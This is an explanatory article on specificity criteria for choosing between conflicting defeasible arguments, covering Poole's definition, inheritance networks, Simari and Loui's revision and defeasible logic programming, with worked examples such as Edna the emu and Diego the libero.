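# Specificity criteria for comparing conflicting defeasible arguments

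## What makes one defeasible argument more specific than another?

Defeasible reasoning is reasoning with rules that have exceptions. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety flies, and will drop the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls reasoning defeasible when the argument is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so true premises support the conclusion but don't guarantee it. Aristotle treated everyday generalisations as holding only "for the most part". Researchers in artificial intelligence took up the subject in the late 1960s and had several formal systems for it by the early 1980s.

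Two arguments built from rules with exceptions may each be acceptable alone yet reach contradictory conclusions about the same case. One way to choose between them is a specificity criterion, which favors the argument that rests on more specific information. Dung and Son (2001), in *An argument-based approach to reasoning with specificity*, distinguish two things people use to conclude that the penguin Tweety does not fly. One is the ordinary knowledge that penguins normally do not fly. The other is the specificity principle that conclusions with more specific support normally prevail, which does not depend on facts about penguins. A usable definition of specificity therefore has to work for any rules, including rules about matters on which nobody has an intuition.

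### The emu example

Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, illustrated the problem with an emu called Edna. The example needs two kinds of rule. A strict rule has no exceptions: whenever its conditions hold, its conclusion holds. A defeasible rule, or default, normally holds, and a reasoner may use it unless something better speaks against it. With ⇒ for strict rules, → for defaults and ¬ for "not", Edna's world looks like this:

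- emu(x) ⇒ bird(x): emus are birds.
- bird(x) → flies(x): birds normally fly.
- emu(x) → ¬flies(x): emus normally do not fly.
- emu(edna) and bird(tweety): Edna is an emu, and Tweety is a bird.

The strict rule that emus are birds is general knowledge, which holds in every situation. The statements about Edna and Tweety are evidence, meaning facts that are true in this case but could have been false. The letter x stands for any individual, and replacing it with "edna" gives an instance of the rule.

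A derivation starts from the facts and applies rules whose conditions are already established. In *A Series of Revisions of David Poole’s Specificity*, Wirth and Stolzenburg treat strict and defeasible rules the same way at this stage. The strict rule alone adds to the facts only that Edna is a bird. The defaults then add that Tweety flies, that Edna flies and that Edna does not fly. Which rules are defeasible matters only once this contradiction has been derived.

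The first step in comparing the two sides is to isolate the defeasible part of each. An argument is a set of instances of defeasible rules which, together with the strict knowledge, derives a conclusion. The argument that Edna does not fly consists of the single instance emu(edna) → ¬flies(edna), and the argument that she flies consists of bird(edna) → flies(edna). The step from "Edna is an emu" to "Edna is a bird" belongs to neither set because it is strict. "Edna is a bird" is still an intermediate claim of the argument that she flies, because the derivation uses it to get from the evidence to the conclusion.

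The puzzle arises only if both flying rules are defaults. In an earlier version of the example, Poole makes "emus do not fly" a strict rule. His system then gives no explanation of Edna's flying, because he requires the defaults in an explanation to be consistent with everything known for certain. Wirth and Stolzenburg do not require this, but they also prefer the argument against flying, because it now uses no defeasible rule.

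The two arguments about Edna rebut each other, meaning that their conclusions are contradictory. Specificity is used to compare arguments that conflict in this way. An argument can also fail by being undercut, when new information gives a reason to doubt that its premises support its conclusion in the case at hand. For example, learning that the lighting is red undercuts the inference from "it looks red" to "it is red", without showing that the thing has some other colour.

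### A narrower class of situations

Almost everyone wants to conclude that Edna does not fly. They reason that emus are a special kind of bird, and that whoever wrote a rule about emus presumably already had birds in mind. Wirth and Stolzenburg trace this preference to the ordinary meaning of "specific", by which one criterion is more specific than another if everything that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For example, "square" is more specific than "rectangle".

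We can extend the idea from criteria to arguments by asking in which situations an argument applies. The argument against flying applies whenever Edna is an emu, while the argument for flying applies whenever she is a bird, so it would also apply if she were a sparrow. Since all emus are birds by the strict rule, the argument against flying applies in a narrower range of situations. An activation set is a set of statements describing a situation in which an argument applies. Together with the general knowledge and the argument's own defeasible rules, these statements are enough to derive the argument's conclusion.

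An argument can also apply to fewer situations simply because it has more conditions. Wirth and Stolzenburg imagine a guest in the house of a grandmother and a noisy grandfather. The guest hears somebody come in noisily but can't see who it is. Most people would bet on the grandfather. One default leads from "somebody is coming in" to "it is grandma", and another leads from "somebody is coming in" and "it is noisy" to "it is grandpa". The argument for the grandfather covers fewer situations because it also requires noise, even though no strict rule connects the conditions here the way "emus are birds" did for Edna.

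The emu argument is properly narrower only if some birds are not emus, and none of the rules above implies this. Wirth and Stolzenburg fill this small gap with a convention about how to write rules. Someone who writes the strict rule "emus are birds" and believes the converse also holds should write down the converse too. When it is missing, a reader may take the inclusion to be proper. This convention seems reasonable, but it makes the verdict depend partly on what was left out, and Wirth and Stolzenburg say that readers can follow the rest of their work without accepting it.

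### Why the facts of the case stay out of the comparison

If we compare the two classes while keeping every known fact, including that Edna is an emu, we consider only situations in which she is an emu. In all of them she is also a bird, so both arguments apply and the two classes coincide. Wirth and Stolzenburg note that keeping the facts would typically remove every difference of this kind.

Poole gets round this by asking what would follow if the facts were different. We want to consider the possibility that Edna is some other bird, because the argument for flying would still apply, which shows that it is more general, but not the possibility that emus are not birds. The comparison therefore keeps the general knowledge and drops the facts of the case, which are used only to determine which arguments exist. Wirth and Stolzenburg add another reason to leave out the facts, which is that people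 do not usually write defaults with one particular situation in mind. They also exclude the defaults when they compare inputs, since the defeasible parts are what they want to compare. This leaves only the general knowledge to determine whether one input is narrower than another.

Much now depends on how the author sorts the knowledge. If the author classifies "Edna is an emu" as general knowledge, both arguments apply in every situation considered, and the difference between them disappears.

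The comparison is harder if "emus are birds" is also a default. Both arguments then start from the fact that Edna is an emu, and the argument that she flies needs a defeasible step to conclude that she is a bird. Under Poole's definition, the direct argument from "emu" to "does not fly" is still more specific. Wirth and Stolzenburg see no clear reason to prefer it. They argue that a default's author does not mean to assert that one class is included in the other in general, and that one cannot say exactly which instances the rule covers. The disagreement matters for any pair of arguments whose intermediate claims rest on defaults.

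### Why counting steps does not work

A simpler criterion might be to prefer the shorter argument, which here is the one against flying, because it gets from Edna to its conclusion in fewer steps. NETL, a knowledge-representation system that Scott Fahlman described in 1979, worked this way. It stored knowledge as an inheritance network, a diagram with nodes for individuals and classes and links for "is a" and "is not a". When two paths through the network led to opposite conclusions, the shorter path prevailed.

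In Edna's network, the path from Edna through "emu" to "does not fly" has two links, and the path through "emu" and "bird" to "flies" has three. The shorter path gives the right answer. If we add a direct link from Edna to "bird", which is true but redundant because the network already implied it, there is also a two-link path from Edna through "bird" to "flies", and the shortest paths to the two conclusions are tied. If we then put a class of farm emus between Edna and "emu", the path to "does not fly" grows to three links, and the shortest path leads to the conclusion that Edna flies, even though neither change added any information that bears on whether she does.

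Touretzky, Horty and Thomason make the same objection in *A Clash of Intuitions*, using an elephant called Clyde. Clyde is a royal elephant, royal elephants are elephants, elephants are gray, and royal elephants are not gray. Adding a redundant link from Clyde straight to "elephant" is enough to make a shortest-path program go wrong.

David Touretzky replaced path length with inferential distance, which is an ordering despite its name. One class is closer to an individual than another if the network contains a path from the individual through the first class to the second. "Emu" is closer to Edna than "bird" is because a path runs from Edna through "emu" to "bird", so what the network records about emus overrides what it records about birds. Adding a direct link from Edna to "bird" or a class of farm emus does not remove that path. Touretzky also found a way to prepare a network in advance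 so that a program could still get the right answers quickly by finding the shortest path.

Inferential distance does not settle every case. Touretzky and colleagues describe a Clyde who is both a royal elephant and an African elephant. Touretzky's original, stricter rule leaves his colour ambiguous, because royal elephants do not lie on the path that runs from Clyde through "African elephant" to "elephant". Erik Sandewall objected that African elephants get their grayness only from being elephants, so the information about royal elephants should win and Clyde is not gray. That seems right for Clyde, but a similar case is less clear. George is a marine and a chaplain. Marines and chaplains are men, and men typically drink beer, but chaplains typically do not. This network has exactly the same shape as Clyde's, so shape cannot distinguish the two cases, but Touretzky and colleagues are much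 less sure that George abstains, since marines may well drink more than other men.

Inheritance networks also remain sensitive to how they are drawn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Makinson observed that they treat a direct link quite differently from a longer path that the network supports. Adding a direct link for a conclusion the network already supports can change other conclusions. Poole wanted a definition based on what follows from what, so that redundant statements would make no difference and the definition would cover arbitrary logical formulas as well as the simple "is a" statements of a network.

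### Priorities by hand and priorities from the rules

Many systems need no specificity criterion because whoever writes the rules declares which ones win, for example that the emu rule beats the bird rule. Raymond Reiter's default logic, one of the first formal systems for defaults, has no specificity built in. Given Edna's rules, it yields two acceptable sets of conclusions, one in which she flies and one in which she does not, with no way to choose between them. Gerhard Brewka's later extension lets the user specify an order of preference among the defaults. Dung and Son call this approach reasoning with explicit specificity, because the user supplies the priorities. They contrast it with implicit specificity, where the system computes the priorities from the rules. Poole's criterion is an early example of the implicit kind. In *Introducing generalized specificity in logic programming*,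 Stolzenburg, García and colleagues (2000) describe their goal as an "inherent and autonomous comparison criterion".

Another manual fix is to write the exception into the general rule, so that "birds normally fly" becomes "birds that are not emus normally fly". This works for Edna, but Poole objects that it destroys modularity, because whoever adds a rule about penguins must know that the rule about birds exists and amend it. With an implicit criterion, one can add general and special rules in any order without changing the old ones.

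A drawback of an implicit criterion is that it can use only what is in the rules. Someone writing rules who trusts one source of defaults more than another can express that trust only by declaring it. People also don't always want the more specific explanation. Poole himself gives machine learning as a counterexample, where the aim is the most general theory that accounts for the observations, within constraints.

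### Strictly more specific, tied or incomparable

Comparing two arguments for specificity does not always favor one of them. The basic relation is "at least as specific as". On the intuitive reading, one argument is at least as specific as another when every situation in which the first applies is also one in which the second applies. One has to check this in both directions. If it holds in only one, as it does for Edna, the argument with the narrower range is strictly more specific, and a reasoner who follows the criterion prefers it.

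If the relation holds both ways, the arguments are equally specific. For example, the defaults "elephants are gray" and "elephants are not gray" produce two conflicting arguments about any elephant, and both need the same input, so they apply in the same situations. Touretzky regarded such a pair as a mistake in the network because, in his view, it makes no sense to believe both that the typical elephant is gray and that it is not. In default logic, the pair is harmless and leaves open whether each elephant is gray.

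When the relation fails in both directions, the arguments are incomparable. Poole's example is Dick, who is a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists. Republicans are normally pro-defence, and people who are pro-defence are normally not pacifists. Some Quakers are not Republicans and some Republicans are not Quakers, so neither argument has the narrower range, and Poole's criterion rightly leaves open whether Dick is a pacifist. A program that counted links would conclude that he is, because the Republican side of the network includes an extra class.

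Poole's result is ambiguous for both Dick and the elephant, but ties and incomparability differ when a third argument is considered. If "at least as specific as" is transitive, as one would expect, tied arguments are interchangeable, since any argument strictly more specific than one is strictly more specific than the other. This does not hold for incomparable arguments. Suppose that animals on Edna's farm normally have clipped wings and do not fly. The argument from her living on the farm is incomparable with both the argument from her being an emu and the argument from her being a bird, yet the emu argument is strictly more specific than the bird argument. Treating incomparable arguments as equal would make the emu and bird arguments equal too.

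## How does Poole's criterion compare two explanations?

Poole treats defaults as hypotheses. Given a set F of facts and a stock of defaults, his system explains a statement g by finding a set D of default instances that is consistent with F and, together with F, entails g. Poole calls D a theory, and in the terms used so far it is an argument. In *Towards solving the multiple extension problem*, Neufeld and Poole (2013) use the same machinery for diagnosis, where the hypotheses are possible faults and g is the observed malfunction. They compare the whole approach to scientific theory formation, except that the user supplies the hypotheses in advance, so the system doesn't have to generate them.

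Edna's flying and her not flying are both explainable in this sense, because each default is consistent with the facts on its own. To compare the two explanations, Poole pairs each theory D with its conclusion g and calls the pair ⟨D, g⟩ a solution. The pair must include the conclusion because one set of defaults can explain several statements, some of which may need less information than others.

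Poole divides F into necessary facts, Fn, which are the general knowledge, and contingent facts, Fc, which are the facts of the case. He likens this division to the one between necessary and contingent truths in modal logic. Poole (1990), in *The Effect of Knowledge on Belief*, argues that handling specificity requires such a distinction between background and contingent knowledge, and that the distinction is natural.

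### The definition

The comparison keeps Fn, drops Fc and puts a "possible fact", Fp, in its place. Fp describes a situation that might have held instead of the actual one, for example that Edna is a bird of some unspecified kind. The solution ⟨D1, g1⟩ is more general than ⟨D2, g2⟩ if some possible fact Fp meets three conditions:

1. Fp, Fn and D1 together entail g1.
2. Fp, Fn and D2 together do not entail g2.
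3. Fp, Fn and D2 together do not entail g1.

We can call such an Fp a witness for the first argument. The first two conditions require it to be an activation set for the first argument but not for the second. The third ensures that g1 depends on D1 in this situation.

"More specific" is the negation of "more general". The first argument is more specific than the second if it has no witness against it, meaning that every possible fact that activates the first argument also activates the second, except those that the third condition excludes. This is the relation "at least as specific as".

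Poole's wording can mislead because two arguments can each be "more general" than the other. Both then have a witness, and they are incomparable. If neither has a witness, they are tied. One argument is strictly more specific only when its rival has a witness and it has none. The symbols can also mislead, because Poole writes ≥ for "more specific", whereas *David Poole's Specificity Revised* (Wirth and Stolzenburg, 2013) reverses the sign so that the smaller argument is the more specific one.

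### Edna's case in full

In Edna's case, Fn contains only the strict rule that emus are birds. We can call the argument that she does not fly the emu argument and the argument that she flies the bird argument. (Poole numbers the two theories and swaps the numbers partway through his calculation, so names are safer.)

We can test whether the bird argument is more general by using "Edna is a bird" as the possible fact. With the bird default, this fact entails that Edna flies, so the first condition holds. With the emu default, it entails neither that she flies nor that she doesn't, because it doesn't imply that she is an emu. All three conditions hold, so the bird argument has a witness.

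The emu argument needs a possible fact from which its default yields "Edna does not fly". Poole finds two candidates:

- "Edna is an emu" fails the second condition. By the strict rule she is also a bird, so the bird default yields that she flies.
- "Edna does not fly" fails the third condition. It entails the emu argument's conclusion whichever defaults we add.

According to Poole, anything else that would work implies one of these two. The emu argument therefore has no witness and is strictly more specific.

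The example also shows why each condition is needed. Without the first, an irrelevant possible fact such as "Tweety is a bird" would be a witness for both arguments, since neither argument can reach its conclusion from it. Without the second, "Edna is an emu" would be a witness for the emu argument even though both arguments apply to emus. Without the third, the emu argument's own conclusion could be a witness for it, which would make the two arguments incomparable.

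The third condition tests whether g1 follows with the help of the rival's defaults, D2. This matters when the two arguments share a default. Poole gives the example of Randy, who is at an emu farm and so is normally an emu. For birds the normal answer is "flies", and for emus it is "runs". A further default, which Poole calls soothsaying, has no conditions and lets the system announce any answer it has. The system can explain both announcements, which do not contradict each other, but we would prefer "runs".

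"Randy is a bird" is a witness for the argument for announcing "flies". A possible witness for the "runs" argument is "the answer is 'runs'", because soothsaying turns that answer into an announcement. But the argument for "flies" also contains soothsaying, so it yields the same announcement, and the third condition excludes the candidate. "Runs" therefore wins, as it should. In 1992 Guillermo Simari and Ronald Loui changed the third condition to leave out D2. Under their version the candidate would count, so Randy's two arguments would be incomparable.

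### What is a possible fact?

Poole never defines "possible fact", and the result for Edna depends on what we allow. If we allow the statement "Edna is an emu or she does not fly", adding the emu default gives "Edna does not fly" in either case, so the first condition holds. If we add the bird default instead, Edna might be an emu, and therefore a bird that flies, or she might be neither an emu nor a bird and not fly. Neither conclusion follows, so the second and third conditions also hold. The emu argument now has a witness, which makes the two arguments incomparable.

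This disjunction implies neither of Poole's two candidates, so his claim that they are the only ones depends on a restriction he doesn't state. A disjunction built the same way, by joining an argument's starting point to its conclusion with "or", would also undo the preference in his next example. The definition works as intended if possible facts are limited to literals (simple statements such as "Edna is a bird", or their negations) and conjunctions of literals.

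Wirth and Stolzenburg build such a restriction into their formal version of Poole's relation. They define a possible fact as a set of literals, each of which the reasoner can derive from the facts of the case using the strict rules and the defaults. "Edna is a bird" qualifies because it follows from her being an emu. Allowing defaults makes no difference for Edna, but it does in the next example.

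### Students, adults and jobs

Fred is a university student. University students are normally adults, adults are normally employed, and university students are normally not employed. All three rules are defaults, and there are no strict rules. The direct argument, {student(fred) → ¬employed(fred)}, concludes that Fred is not employed. The indirect argument, {student(fred) → adult(fred), adult(fred) → employed(fred)}, concludes first that Fred is an adult and then that he is employed.

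"Fred is an adult" is a witness for the indirect argument because, with the default about adults, it implies that Fred is employed, but it does not activate the direct argument. The only candidates for a witness for the direct argument are "Fred is a student", which also activates the indirect argument, and "Fred is not employed", which is the direct argument's own conclusion. The direct argument therefore has no witness, which makes it strictly more specific. Poole wants this result because we have more explicit knowledge about students than about adults in general.

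The result stays the same if "students are adults" becomes a strict rule. Poole adds that any combination of facts and defaults that leads from "student" to "adult" would give the same result.

If "adults are employed" becomes strict instead, the preference disappears. Given general knowledge alone, "Fred is an adult" now entails that Fred is employed, so this conclusion also follows when we add the direct argument's default. The third condition therefore fails, the indirect argument no longer has a witness, and the two arguments are tied. The two remaining defaults lead from "student" to "adult" and from "student" to "not employed". The strict rule makes these consequences incompatible, but both defaults are about students, so neither is more specific than the other.

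The original result depends on treating "Fred is an adult" as a possible starting point, although in Fred's case only a default supports it. If we replaced the two steps of the indirect argument with a single default, "students are normally employed", it would start from the same information as the direct argument, and the two would be tied. So the indirect argument loses only because it passes through an intermediate claim. Wirth and Stolzenburg object to this because they think that inserting an intermediate claim should not make an argument less specific.

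For Fred, I think Poole's reason is better. Whoever wrote the default about adults was generalizing about a group that consists mostly of non-students, and a default written about students would be different evidence. The objection is stronger when the intermediate claim only names a stage of the reasoning and nobody knows anything about it independently. Poole's definition treats the two situations alike because it depends only on which claims follow from which.

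### Quakers and Republicans

Dick is both a Quaker and a Republican, and both arguments about him have a witness. Given only "Dick is a Republican", we can infer "pro-defence" and then "not a pacifist", but the Quaker default does not apply. Given only "Dick is a Quaker", we can infer "pacifist", but the Republican defaults do not apply. Each argument is therefore more general than the other in Poole's sense, so they are incomparable.

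The additional step on the Republican side doesn't change the result here, because it adds a second witness, "Dick is pro-defence", to an argument that already had one. The result would change if we added a strict rule that all Quakers are Republicans. "Dick is a Quaker" would then activate both arguments, the Quaker argument would lose its witness, and we would conclude that Dick is a pacifist.

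### When two winners lose together

Poole's last example combines two copies of the student case. He uses only letters, but we can use Fred for one copy and Edna for the other if we make "emus are birds" a default. The direct arguments conclude that Fred is not employed and that Edna does not fly. Each is strictly more specific than the indirect argument against it, which goes through "adult" for Fred and "bird" for Edna.

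We can now add two strict rules. If Fred is not employed and Edna does not fly, then g1 holds. If Fred is employed and Edna flies, then g2 holds. The argument for g1 combines the two direct arguments, and the argument for g2 combines the two indirect ones. One would expect the argument for g1 to win, since each of its parts wins separately.

But the two combined arguments are incomparable, because each has a witness. For g1, the witness is the possible fact "Fred is a student and Edna does not fly". The direct default about Fred gives "not employed", and the possible fact already includes "Edna does not fly", so g1 follows. With the indirect defaults, Fred is employed and Edna still does not fly, so neither g2 nor g1 follows. By the same method, Wirth and Stolzenburg use "Fred is a student and Edna flies" as a witness for g2.

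The weak point is the third condition, which prevents an argument's whole conclusion from serving as a witness but allows half of it, so the defaults only have to supply the other half. Poole calls the result "seemingly unintuitive" and notes that requiring the possible fact to be compatible with the first argument's defaults would not fix it. This witness is already compatible with them, since the direct argument about Edna also concludes that she doesn't fly.

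Wirth and Stolzenburg consider this a serious failure. In their geometric analogy, squares are a special kind of rectangle and circles a special kind of ellipse, so squares drawn inside circles should form a narrower class than rectangles drawn inside ellipses. They require any useful specificity relation to behave the same way. They get the same result when one of the disputed defaults that lead to the intermediate claims becomes strict, and the witness for g1 still works when both do, so those defaults are not the source of the problem. Their replacement for Poole's relation treats the two combined arguments in his example as tied, and it also restores the transitivity that his lacks. Under Poole's own definition, we cannot rank two long arguments by ranking their parts and combining the results.

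### Defaults that also work backwards

Poole writes "birds normally fly" as an assumption of the form bird(x) ⊃ flies(x), where ⊃ is the material implication of ordinary logic. This formula is equivalent to its contrapositive, so anyone who assumes the default can also infer from "x does not fly" that x is not a bird. In Reiter's default logic, by contrast, the default is a rule of inference that leads only from "bird" to "flies".

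This produces some explanations that whoever wrote the rules may not have intended. Suppose we know only that Tweety is a bird. We can assume both that Tweety flies if it is a bird and that Tweety does not fly if it is an emu. The first assumption implies that Tweety flies, and the contrapositive of the second then implies that Tweety is not an emu.

That seems reasonable for one unusual kind of bird, but the same reasoning applies to penguins, ostriches and every other kind that normally doesn't fly. *Conditioning on Disjunctive Knowledge* notes that many writers see the lottery paradox in such default proofs by contradiction. In a large lottery, it is reasonable to believe that any given ticket will lose, even though one of them will win.

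Specificity helps when there is evidence about the particular case. Suppose Tweety is at the emu farm, where animals are normally emus. The defaults that birds fly and that emus don't, together with the strict rule that emus are birds, entail that Tweety is not an emu, because an emu would have to both fly and not fly. This argument applies in every situation, so by Poole's definition the argument from the farm that Tweety is an emu is strictly more specific. Without such evidence, nothing opposes the conclusion that Tweety is not an emu.

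Wirth and Stolzenburg avoid contrapositives. Their rules work only forwards, and "does not fly" behaves in derivations like a separate predicate with no logical connection to "flies". The examples of Edna, Fred and the two combined arguments have the same results in both versions, so none of those results depends on using defaults backwards.

### One preference among several

As his machine-learning example suggests, Poole does not offer specificity as a universal rule. He says that the right preference may vary by domain, and that there may be domain-specific knowledge about which explanation is better. In diagnosis, for example, we care about the theory itself because it is the diagnosis, whereas in default reasoning we mostly want to know whether the theory's conclusion is true.

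Neufeld and Poole divide the ways of choosing between explanations into two classes, and specificity belongs to the class that relies on information implicit in the problem statement. Their example is Dracula, a dead bat, with the defaults that mammals don't fly, bats fly and dead bats don't. We want to predict that Dracula does not fly because dead bats don't, and we prefer this explanation both to the one that he flies because he is a bat and to the one that he does not fly because he is a mammal. The dead-bat and mammal explanations both conclude that he does not fly, so specificity can also choose between two reasons for the same conclusion.

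The second class treats all consistent explanations as possibilities and compares them by some measurable property, such as likelihood or cost. Neufeld and Poole require that an explanation never score better for making additional assumptions, and they show that ordinary probability meets this requirement. They call these comparisons heuristic because making them depends on other kinds of knowledge about the domain. Finding the most likely diagnosis, for example, requires probabilities, or at least assumptions from which to calculate them.

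## What did Simari and Loui change, and how is their relation used?

Poole's criterion compares two explanations at a time. A reasoner with many arguments needs more, because the winner of one comparison may lose to a third argument, and the first loser may then become acceptable again. Guillermo Simari and Ronald Loui built a system that keeps comparing arguments through such chains of defeat. *A Mathematical Treatment of Defeasible Reasoning and its Implementation* (Simari and Loui, 1989) combines Poole's specificity with the philosopher John Pollock's theory of warrant. Specificity decides between two arguments, and a conclusion is warranted when its argument survives all the counterarguments the reasoner can build. Simari and Loui (1992) published the work under the same title in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

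Loui had already addressed the comparison problem in *A Presumptive System of Defeasible Inference* (1986), where he proposed ordering competing sets of conclusions using only knowledge implicit in the rules. His objectives were close to Poole's, but his logic differed. In *Computing Generalized Specificity*, Stolzenburg, García and colleagues (2003) credit the first definition of the specificity criterion jointly to Poole's article and Loui's *Defeat Among Arguments* (1987).

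An argument in Simari and Loui's system is a minimal, consistent set of defeasible rules that supports a conclusion. For the implementation, they restrict the language to Horn clauses, which are rules with simple conditions and a single conclusion, and restrict the defaults similarly. They prove that the search for justified conclusions always terminates.

Simari and Loui also group equally specific arguments into classes and claim an order among the classes. In *Defeasible Logic Programming*, García and Simari define equal specificity narrowly. Two arguments are equally specific only if they consist of the same defaults and each conclusion can be derived from the other using the strict knowledge. Such arguments can never contradict each other, so two conflicting arguments that need the same input, like the two about the elephant's colour, are tied but belong to different classes. An order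 on the classes would have to be transitive, but Wirth and Stolzenburg later showed that the lemma asserting transitivity is false.

### The change to the third condition

Simari and Loui leave the rival's defaults out of Poole's third condition. In their version, a possible fact is discounted only if it entails the argument's conclusion with the strict rules alone. The change makes no difference for Edna.

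Under the new condition, the situations that count for an argument depend only on that argument and the strict rules, so we can list them once and use the list to compare the argument with every rival. Wirth and Stolzenburg find this more appropriate for something meant to work like a measure, and the new condition became the standard version.

### Defeasible logic programming

The relation is best known from defeasible logic programming, or DeLP. In ordinary logic programming, a program consists of facts and rules, and the computer answers queries by deriving them from the program. DeLP adds defeasible rules. Every rule has one or more literals as conditions and a single literal as its conclusion, and it can't be used in contrapositive form. The facts and ordinary rules, which make up the strict part of a program, must not lead to contradictions, but the program as a whole usually does.

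Stolzenburg and colleagues came to the subject through RoboCup, a football competition for robots, and their main example is about football. A libero is a defender who plays behind the others.

- libero(x) ⇒ player(x) and goalie(x) ⇒ player(x): liberos and goalies are players.
- goalie(x) ⇒ ¬kick(x): goalies do not kick.
- player(x) → kick(x): players normally kick.
- libero(x) → ¬kick(x): liberos normally do not kick.
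- libero(x) ∧ eager(x) → kick(x): eager liberos normally kick.
- libero(diego), eager(diego) and goalie(oli): Diego is an eager libero, and Oli is a goalie.

In an argument ⟨A, h⟩, A is a set of instances of defaults that, together with the facts and strict rules, derives h. A must be consistent with those facts and rules, and no proper subset of A may be enough to derive h.

The second condition rules out any argument that Oli kicks, so no comparison is needed. He is a player, and players normally kick, but the strict rule about goalies implies that he doesn't, so adding the default would produce a contradiction. The argument that he doesn't kick is the empty set, and nothing can defeat it.

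Wirth and Stolzenburg drop the second and third conditions because people do make contradictory and padded arguments. They also note that the comparison doesn't need minimality, since every argument contains a minimal one that is at least as specific.

### The definition

Let ΠG be the strict rules without the facts, and let F be the set of all literals that the whole program can derive, using both strict rules and defaults. F may contain contradictory literals, such as "kicks" and "does not kick" for Diego. The symbol ⊢ means "derives", and ⊬ means "does not derive".

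The argument ⟨A1, h1⟩ is at least as specific as ⟨A2, h2⟩ if the following holds for every subset H of F:

- If ΠG ∪ H ∪ A1 ⊢ h1 and ΠG ∪ H ⊬ h1, then ΠG ∪ H ∪ A2 ⊢ h2.

It is strictly more specific if, in addition, F has some subset H′ for which the following holds:

- ΠG ∪ H′ ∪ A2 ⊢ h2, ΠG ∪ H′ ⊬ h2 and ΠG ∪ H′ ∪ A1 ⊬ h1.

(The 2003 article prints H for the last H′. García and Simari have it right.)

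H describes a situation. If the first argument reaches its conclusion in that situation, and needs its defaults to do so, then the second argument must reach its conclusion there too. Stolzenburg and colleagues call the requirement that the argument need its defaults the non-triviality condition. H′ is a situation in which only the second argument reaches its conclusion, so it is a witness for the second argument in the sense we used for Poole.

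Because H contains only literals from F, the disjunction that undid Poole's verdict about Edna can't appear.

The non-triviality condition can produce an odd tie when an argument uses no defaults. No situation counts for such an argument, so it is at least as specific as any other, but another argument can also be at least as specific as it. Wirth and Stolzenburg give the example of a thirsty person, with a strict rule that the thirsty have a drink and a default that they have a beer. The two arguments are tied, although one would want to prefer the strict one. This matters little in DeLP, because no argument can attack a strictly derived conclusion.

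### Does Diego kick?

There are three arguments about Diego, each with a single default:

| Argument | Default | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Libero argument | libero(diego) → ¬kick(diego) | does not kick |
| Player argument | player(diego) → kick(diego) | kicks |
| Eager argument | libero(diego) ∧ eager(diego) → kick(diego) | kicks |

The libero argument is strictly more specific than the player argument. Any situation that counts for the libero argument includes "Diego is a libero". By the strict rule he is then a player, which activates the player argument too. However, "Diego is a player" activates the player argument but not the libero argument.

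As with Edna, the argument's own conclusion, "Diego does not kick", can't serve as a witness, because the non-triviality condition excludes it.

The eager argument needs two statements, that Diego is a libero and that he is eager. Any situation with both also activates the libero argument, while "Diego is a libero" alone activates only the libero argument. So the eager argument is strictly more specific than the libero argument. It is also strictly more specific than the player argument, even though both conclude that Diego kicks.

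Stolzenburg and colleagues name these two advantages. An argument is "more precise" if it uses more information, as the eager argument does compared with the libero argument. It is "more concise" if it reaches its conclusion more directly. The libero argument is more concise than the player argument because it doesn't need the strict step from "libero" to "player".

Despite the phrase "more concise", the definition doesn't count steps or anything else, so the redundant links and extra classes that lead a shortest-path program to wrong answers make no difference here. Wirth and Stolzenburg say that, as far as they know, nobody had defined "more concise" formally. They describe it as favouring an argument that needs the conditions of a strict rule over one that needs only the rule's conclusion.

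### Where the change matters

Wirth and Stolzenburg write that they hadn't yet come across an example in which Poole's version and the new one give different results. Randy's soothsaying default is such an example. Stolzenburg and colleagues have another, which they devised to show a difficulty in computing the relation. In a slightly shortened form, the facts are b, c and d, and the rules are:

- d → a
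- b → f
- a ∧ b ∧ c → x
- a ∧ b → ¬x
- a ∧ f ⇒ x

The arguments for x and ¬x both use the first default to obtain a. The argument for x then needs b and c, while the argument for ¬x needs only b. We expect x to win because its argument is more precise, and it does under Poole's definition.

Under Simari and Loui's version, the situation {d, f} makes the two arguments incomparable. The argument for x contains the default d → a, and the strict rule then gives x, but the rival can't reach ¬x because b is missing. Poole would discount this situation, since the rival also contains d → a and so also yields x. Poole's wording gives the better answer in both examples, but the simpler condition has this drawback only when the arguments share a default, as they do here.

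### Comparing arguments instead of rules

Some systems, such as Donald Nute's defeasible logic, settle conflicts by comparing two rules. Stolzenburg and colleagues use a small example to show what can go wrong:

- q(x) ⇒ s(x)
- q(x) → p(x)
- q(x) ∧ s(x) → ¬p(x)
- q(a) is a fact.

The second default's extra condition adds nothing here, because everything that is q is also s. Any situation that activates one argument activates the other, so the two arguments are equally specific and neither conclusion is preferred. Someone assigning priorities to rules would probably rank the second default higher because of its extra condition, and conclude ¬p(a).

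If we remove the strict rule and add s(a) as a fact, s(a) no longer follows from q(a). Then q(a) still activates the argument for p(a) but no longer activates the argument for ¬p(a), which is now strictly more specific. The defaults are the same in both programs, but a programmer who could get the right result in the first program by leaving them unranked would have to add a priority for the second.

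The result can also change when only the facts change. Dung and Son give an example with a chain of defaults from d to c, from c to b and from b to a, and a direct default from d to ¬a. If d is the only fact, the direct argument wins, as Fred's did. If the facts are d, b and ¬c, the chain is broken at c, and b is independent information. Neither d nor b activates the opposing argument, so the two arguments are incomparable and a is undecided. A fixed priority taken from the first case would still give ¬a.

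Dung and Son used this example against systems that compute priorities from the rules alone. Stolzenburg and colleagues show that their relation handles the example correctly, although Dung and Son had denied that the relation was sensitive to the evidence in this way. The facts affect the result by changing which arguments exist and what F contains, even though the comparison itself does not use the facts.

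### From a comparison to an answer

A counterargument can attack any intermediate claim of an argument. In García and Simari's example, Tina is a chicken. Chickens are birds, birds normally fly, chickens normally don't, and animals that fly normally nest in trees. The argument that Tina nests in trees depends on the claim that she flies, and the default that chickens normally don't fly attacks that claim. The system compares the attacker only with the part of the argument that supports the disputed claim, here the single default that birds normally fly. Two claims can also conflict indirectly, if a contradiction follows from them under the strict rules.

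There are three possible outcomes:

- If the attacker is strictly more specific than the part it attacks, it is a proper defeater.
- If neither is strictly more specific, the attacker is a blocking defeater.
- If the attacked part is strictly more specific, the attack fails.

The chicken default is a proper defeater. The Quaker and Republican arguments about Dick are blocking defeaters of each other. The two arguments in the p, q, s example are too, because the system treats ties and incomparable arguments alike.

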